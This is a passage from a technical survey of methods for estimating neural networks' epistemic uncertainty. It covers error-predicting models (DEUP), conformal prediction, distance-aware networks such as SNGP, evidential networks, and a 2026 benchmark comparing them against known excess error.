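The algorithm also has a limitation that they do not discuss. The size of its shifts depends on the total number of observations and input features, but not on how many observations lie near the chosen input. If the network predicts the same distribution at two inputs, the method assigns them the same epistemic uncertainty, even if one has a thousand nearby observations showing that the outcome is noisy and the other has none.

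## Estimating uncertainty from held-out errors or distance to the data

When a network fits every training point, its training errors are all zero and can't show where its predictions are weak. Its uncertainty can instead be estimated from its errors on held-out data or from the distance between a new input and the training inputs. Both methods work with a single network, but each needs an assumption, because neither held-out errors nor distance determines the error at a new input.

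### Predicting the network's errors

DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. With a separate set of held-out examples, the method of Lahlou and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train the main network on the training set.
2. Calculate its loss on each held-out example.
3. Train a second model to predict this loss from the input.
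4. At a new input, subtract an estimate of the noise from the second model's prediction.

Subtracting the noise variance from the second model's predicted squared error gives an estimate of the excess error. For example, if the predicted squared error is 5 and the noise variance is 1, the estimate is 4.

The noise has to be estimated separately. If the outcomes are known to be noise-free, the estimate is zero. If a laboratory can repeat a measurement at the same input, the variance of the repeats estimates the noise. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues do not subtract the noise from the predicted loss, and treat that loss as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This is adequate for ranking inputs only if the noise is about the same at every input.

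If there are no held-out examples, one can train temporary models on part of the training set and measure their errors on the rest. In the two-point example, training from zero on (1, 0, 0) alone gives a prediction of 0 at (0, 1, 0), where the answer is 2, for a squared error of 4. Training on (0, 1, 0) alone gives a squared error of 1 at (1, 0, 0). These errors become the second model's targets. If the second model is also linear, starts from zero and receives only the input, it learns x₁ + 4x₂. It then predicts no error at (0, 0, 1) because, like the main model, it has no data there.

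Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model extra features, such as the density of the training data around the input or the variance from a Gaussian process. Their tests confirmed that the input alone was not enough. In the example, the Gaussian process variance under a standard normal prior is 1 at each left-out input and also 1 at (0, 0, 1) after training on both observations. A second model that uses only this variance predicts the average of the two errors, 2.5.

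This is the prior variance we estimated earlier from the answers 1 and 2, and it depends on the same assumption, that the third weight is about as large as the other two. If the third weight is 5, the squared error at (0, 0, 1) is 25. Instead of using a prior, DEUP assumes that inputs with similar features have similar errors, even far from all the held-out data.

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on a CIFAR-10 classifier. To collect errors on unfamiliar images, they left out whole classes when training the temporary networks. The second model used a density estimate and the variance from DUE, a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. On photographs of house numbers, DEUP's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the classifier's actual loss, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.378 for DUE alone. DEUP and the ensemble both scored 0.933 at telling house numbers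 from CIFAR-10 images, where 0.5 is chance.

The improvement is modest. The correct answer for every house number in the test was "none of the ten classes", so the loss depended only on the classifier's probabilities. The test does not show whether DEUP can predict errors when the correct label varies from image to image.

DEUP suits systems that choose which data to collect, because they can test the current model on each new outcome before adding it to the training set. In a search for the maximum of a ten-dimensional function with many local peaks, DEUP consistently reached the global maximum over three runs, while a standard Gaussian process method got stuck.

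### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to put a range around each prediction. In its simplest form, it sets aside a calibration set that plays no part in training. Suppose a trained network's absolute errors on nine calibration examples, in increasing order, are

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4.

For 80% coverage, the threshold is the error in position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 1.9. If the network predicts 7 at a new input, the range runs from 5.1 to 8.9. When the position is not a whole number, the method rounds it up.

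The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when we rank all ten errors. It is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in that case the range contains the outcome. A 95% guarantee would require a tenth calibration error, but there are only nine, so the range would have to be infinite.

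Gibson (2025) points out in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds for finite samples and any underlying model. An exact fit does not weaken the guarantee, because it relies only on errors on examples the network was not trained on. If training errors were used instead, the threshold would be zero and every range would shrink to a single number. The guarantee assumes exchangeability rather than a prior, and this assumption fails when new inputs differ systematically from the calibration set.

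The guaranteed coverage is an average over calibration sets and new examples, so it may not hold for a particular input. In the two-point example, let the true weights be (1, 2, 5) and the fitted weights (1, 2, 0), with no noise. Suppose 95% of inputs have a third coordinate of zero and the other 5% are (0, 0, 1). The error is 0 for the first group and 5 for the second. With a large calibration set and a target of 90%, the threshold is almost certainly zero. The ranges then contain the true value 95% of the time, but at (0, 0, 1) the range contains only 0, while the true value is 5.

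The width of the ranges also reflects both noise and lack of knowledge. If the network predicts the true average but outcomes are noisy, the range is wide and more data will not narrow it. Dividing each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate for that input lets the width vary between inputs. The average guarantee still holds, but the estimate determines which inputs get wide ranges.

Gibson's own method approximates the effect of Bayesian bootstrap weights without retraining. It uses held-out data to calibrate how much these weights vary, but this does not guarantee coverage. On ten standard test functions, its nominal 90% ranges contained 86% of the test outcomes on average, and between 70% and 97.5% on individual functions. Bayesian neural networks also averaged 86% according to the paper's table, although the text reports about 55%.

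This tuning cannot help a network that fits every point under squared error, because the approximation then stays the same however much the data weights vary. Gibson warns that the approximation can understate uncertainty in overparameterised models.

### Distance-aware networks

An ordinary classifier can be almost certain about inputs far from its training data, whereas a distance-aware network becomes less confident as inputs move away from that data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, justify this with a worst-case argument. If unfamiliar inputs could have any label, giving every label the same probability minimises the largest possible loss. They acknowledge that equal probabilities are too cautious when new inputs resemble known ones, as pickup trucks resemble trucks.

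Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The Gaussian process takes as its input the hidden features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers compute. Its variance v rises as these features move away from those of the training examples. With two classes, SNGP shrinks the score s to

s/√(1 + πv/8).

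A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if v is 0, but only 0.86 if v is 10.

This fails if the earlier layers give different inputs the same features, a problem called feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a classifier can learn to discard much of its input if the rest is enough to label the training data. In the two-point example, the first two coordinates are enough to separate "plus" at (1, 0, 0) from "minus" at (0, 1, 0). If the hidden layers drop the third coordinate, (1, 0, 5) has the same features as (1, 0, 0), and the Gaussian process gives both inputs the same low variance.

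SNGP counters this by limiting the weights of the hidden layers. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(h) to its input h. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between those inputs, where c is below one. The block's outputs are then at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c times as far apart as its inputs, so two different inputs cannot produce the same output. SNGP enforces such a limit with spectral normalisation, which scales down any weight matrix that stretches distances too much.

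The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance could shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. Layers that reduce the number of features also lose information. Liu and colleagues therefore aim only to preserve distances approximately.

SNGP still uses a prior, because the kernel of its Gaussian process encodes the assumption that outcomes can differ more when hidden features are farther apart. Liu and colleagues set the scale of the variance using held-out data, because estimates from training data that the network has overfitted are unreliable. But the held-out examples resemble the training data, so we cannot use them to check whether the scale is right far from that data.

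The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns measure how well each method's confidence distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Calibration error | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.8% | 15.3% | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0.964 | 0.902 |
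| SNGP | 1.7% | 9.9% | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 1.1% | 9.2% | 0.947 | 0.914 |

SNGP uses only one network and came close to the ensemble, although the ensemble was slightly more accurate (96.4% against 95.7%). Almost all the improvement over the ordinary network came from the Gaussian process layer. Adding spectral normalisation made no clear difference on these images.

It mattered more in a test on language. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by current standards, to identify which of 150 services a user wanted, then tested whether it could detect requests that fitted none of them. The ordinary network scored 0.897 on detection, the Gaussian process layer alone 0.941, SNGP 0.969 and a deep ensemble 0.964. The ensemble was again more accurate than SNGP on familiar requests, at 97.5% against 96.6%. Because this task has a fixed list of answers, the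 result may not carry over to models that write free text.

Postels and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested SNGP and several related methods on increasingly corrupted images and on street scenes to see whether uncertainty rose where predictions got worse. The methods detected unfamiliar images well, but their uncertainty estimates predicted errors on shifted images poorly. For some methods, how strongly the hidden layers were constrained had little relation to either result. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats the warning that such estimates are sensitive to architecture and training, and adds that these methods cannot represent several distinct explanations of the same data.

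*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a related method that measures how densely the training examples' features surround those of the new input, and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Because the method relies on these features, it needs the same protection against feature collapse.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs its epistemic uncertainty directly. With two classes, it gives two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution over the probability of "plus". The prediction is the mean, a/(a + b), and the total a + b acts like a number of observations. For example, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both predict 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.025.

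A training label, however, does not indicate how large a + b should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, analysed the two usual ways to train such networks. Some methods calculate the logarithmic loss of the mean prediction. If the label is "plus", this loss is 0.693 nats for both Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200), so training does not favour either. Other methods average the loss over the distribution, which gives 0.833 nats for Beta(2, 2) and 0.694 for Beta(200, 200). This average is always lower for the narrower of two distributions with the same mean, so the epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero however few data there are.

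Designers usually add a penalty for low uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues show that the penalty's strength sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training points as a whole. This strength, which the designer has to choose, therefore plays the same role as a prior's scale.

They compared evidential networks with how much the predictions of ordinary networks varied across 100 fresh training datasets. The data had one input variable, and the true probability of one label lay between 0.5 and 0.9. With 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples, the evidential networks' 95% bands differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data. None of the six penalty strengths they tried clearly removed the mismatch. When they trained on the loss of the mean prediction with no penalty, 40 runs on the same data gave widely different values of a and b.

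Even a perfect match with their reference distribution might not be enough. In the two-point example, if training starts from zero and the answers at the same two inputs are noise-free, that distribution would have no spread at (0, 0, 1).

Evidential networks can still rank inputs well. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they can succeed at detection despite poor uncertainty estimates.

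### Comparisons with known excess error

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested 14 methods against the excess error itself. They used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people, and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. They did not test DEUP or conformal prediction, and they used only image datasets.

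For each method, they accepted images in order of increasing epistemic uncertainty and averaged the excess error of the accepted images over all acceptance rates. They then rescaled this average so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1. The table also gives the average before rescaling, which depends on the size of a network's errors as well as their order. Lower is better except in the last column.

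| Method | Order, log loss | Order, Brier score | Excess error before rescaling, log loss | Detecting CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.861 |
| SNGP | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.816 |
| Feature density | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.899 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.902 |

Under log loss, the evidential network ordered the images better than any other method. But its excess error before rescaling was the worst of the 14 methods, about six times the ensemble's, because its predicted probabilities were much less accurate. Under the Brier score, its ordering was second to last. The choice between these methods therefore depends on which loss matters and whether a ranking is enough.

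Methods that were good at detecting unfamiliar images did not reliably perform well on excess error. Under log loss, the correlation between the methods' rankings on the two tasks was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, and 0.04 when they came from less similar datasets. This weakens the case for distance-aware and evidential networks, because much of the evidence for them comes from detection tests.

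The comparison also raises doubts about whether current methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Under log loss, 13 of the 14 methods ranked images by excess error better with their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty than with their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This is partly because the networks usually had the largest excess error on the images people disagreed about most (the rank correlation was 0.87), so a good estimate of either quantity would also rank images by the other.

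Paplhám and colleagues ran a stricter test on two smaller datasets in which total error and excess error ranked the images differently. They looked for the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates, to see whether it could limit both kinds of error better than either estimate alone or their plain sum. For the typical method, the weighted sum closed only 4% of the remaining gap to the best possible result on one dataset and 9% on the other.
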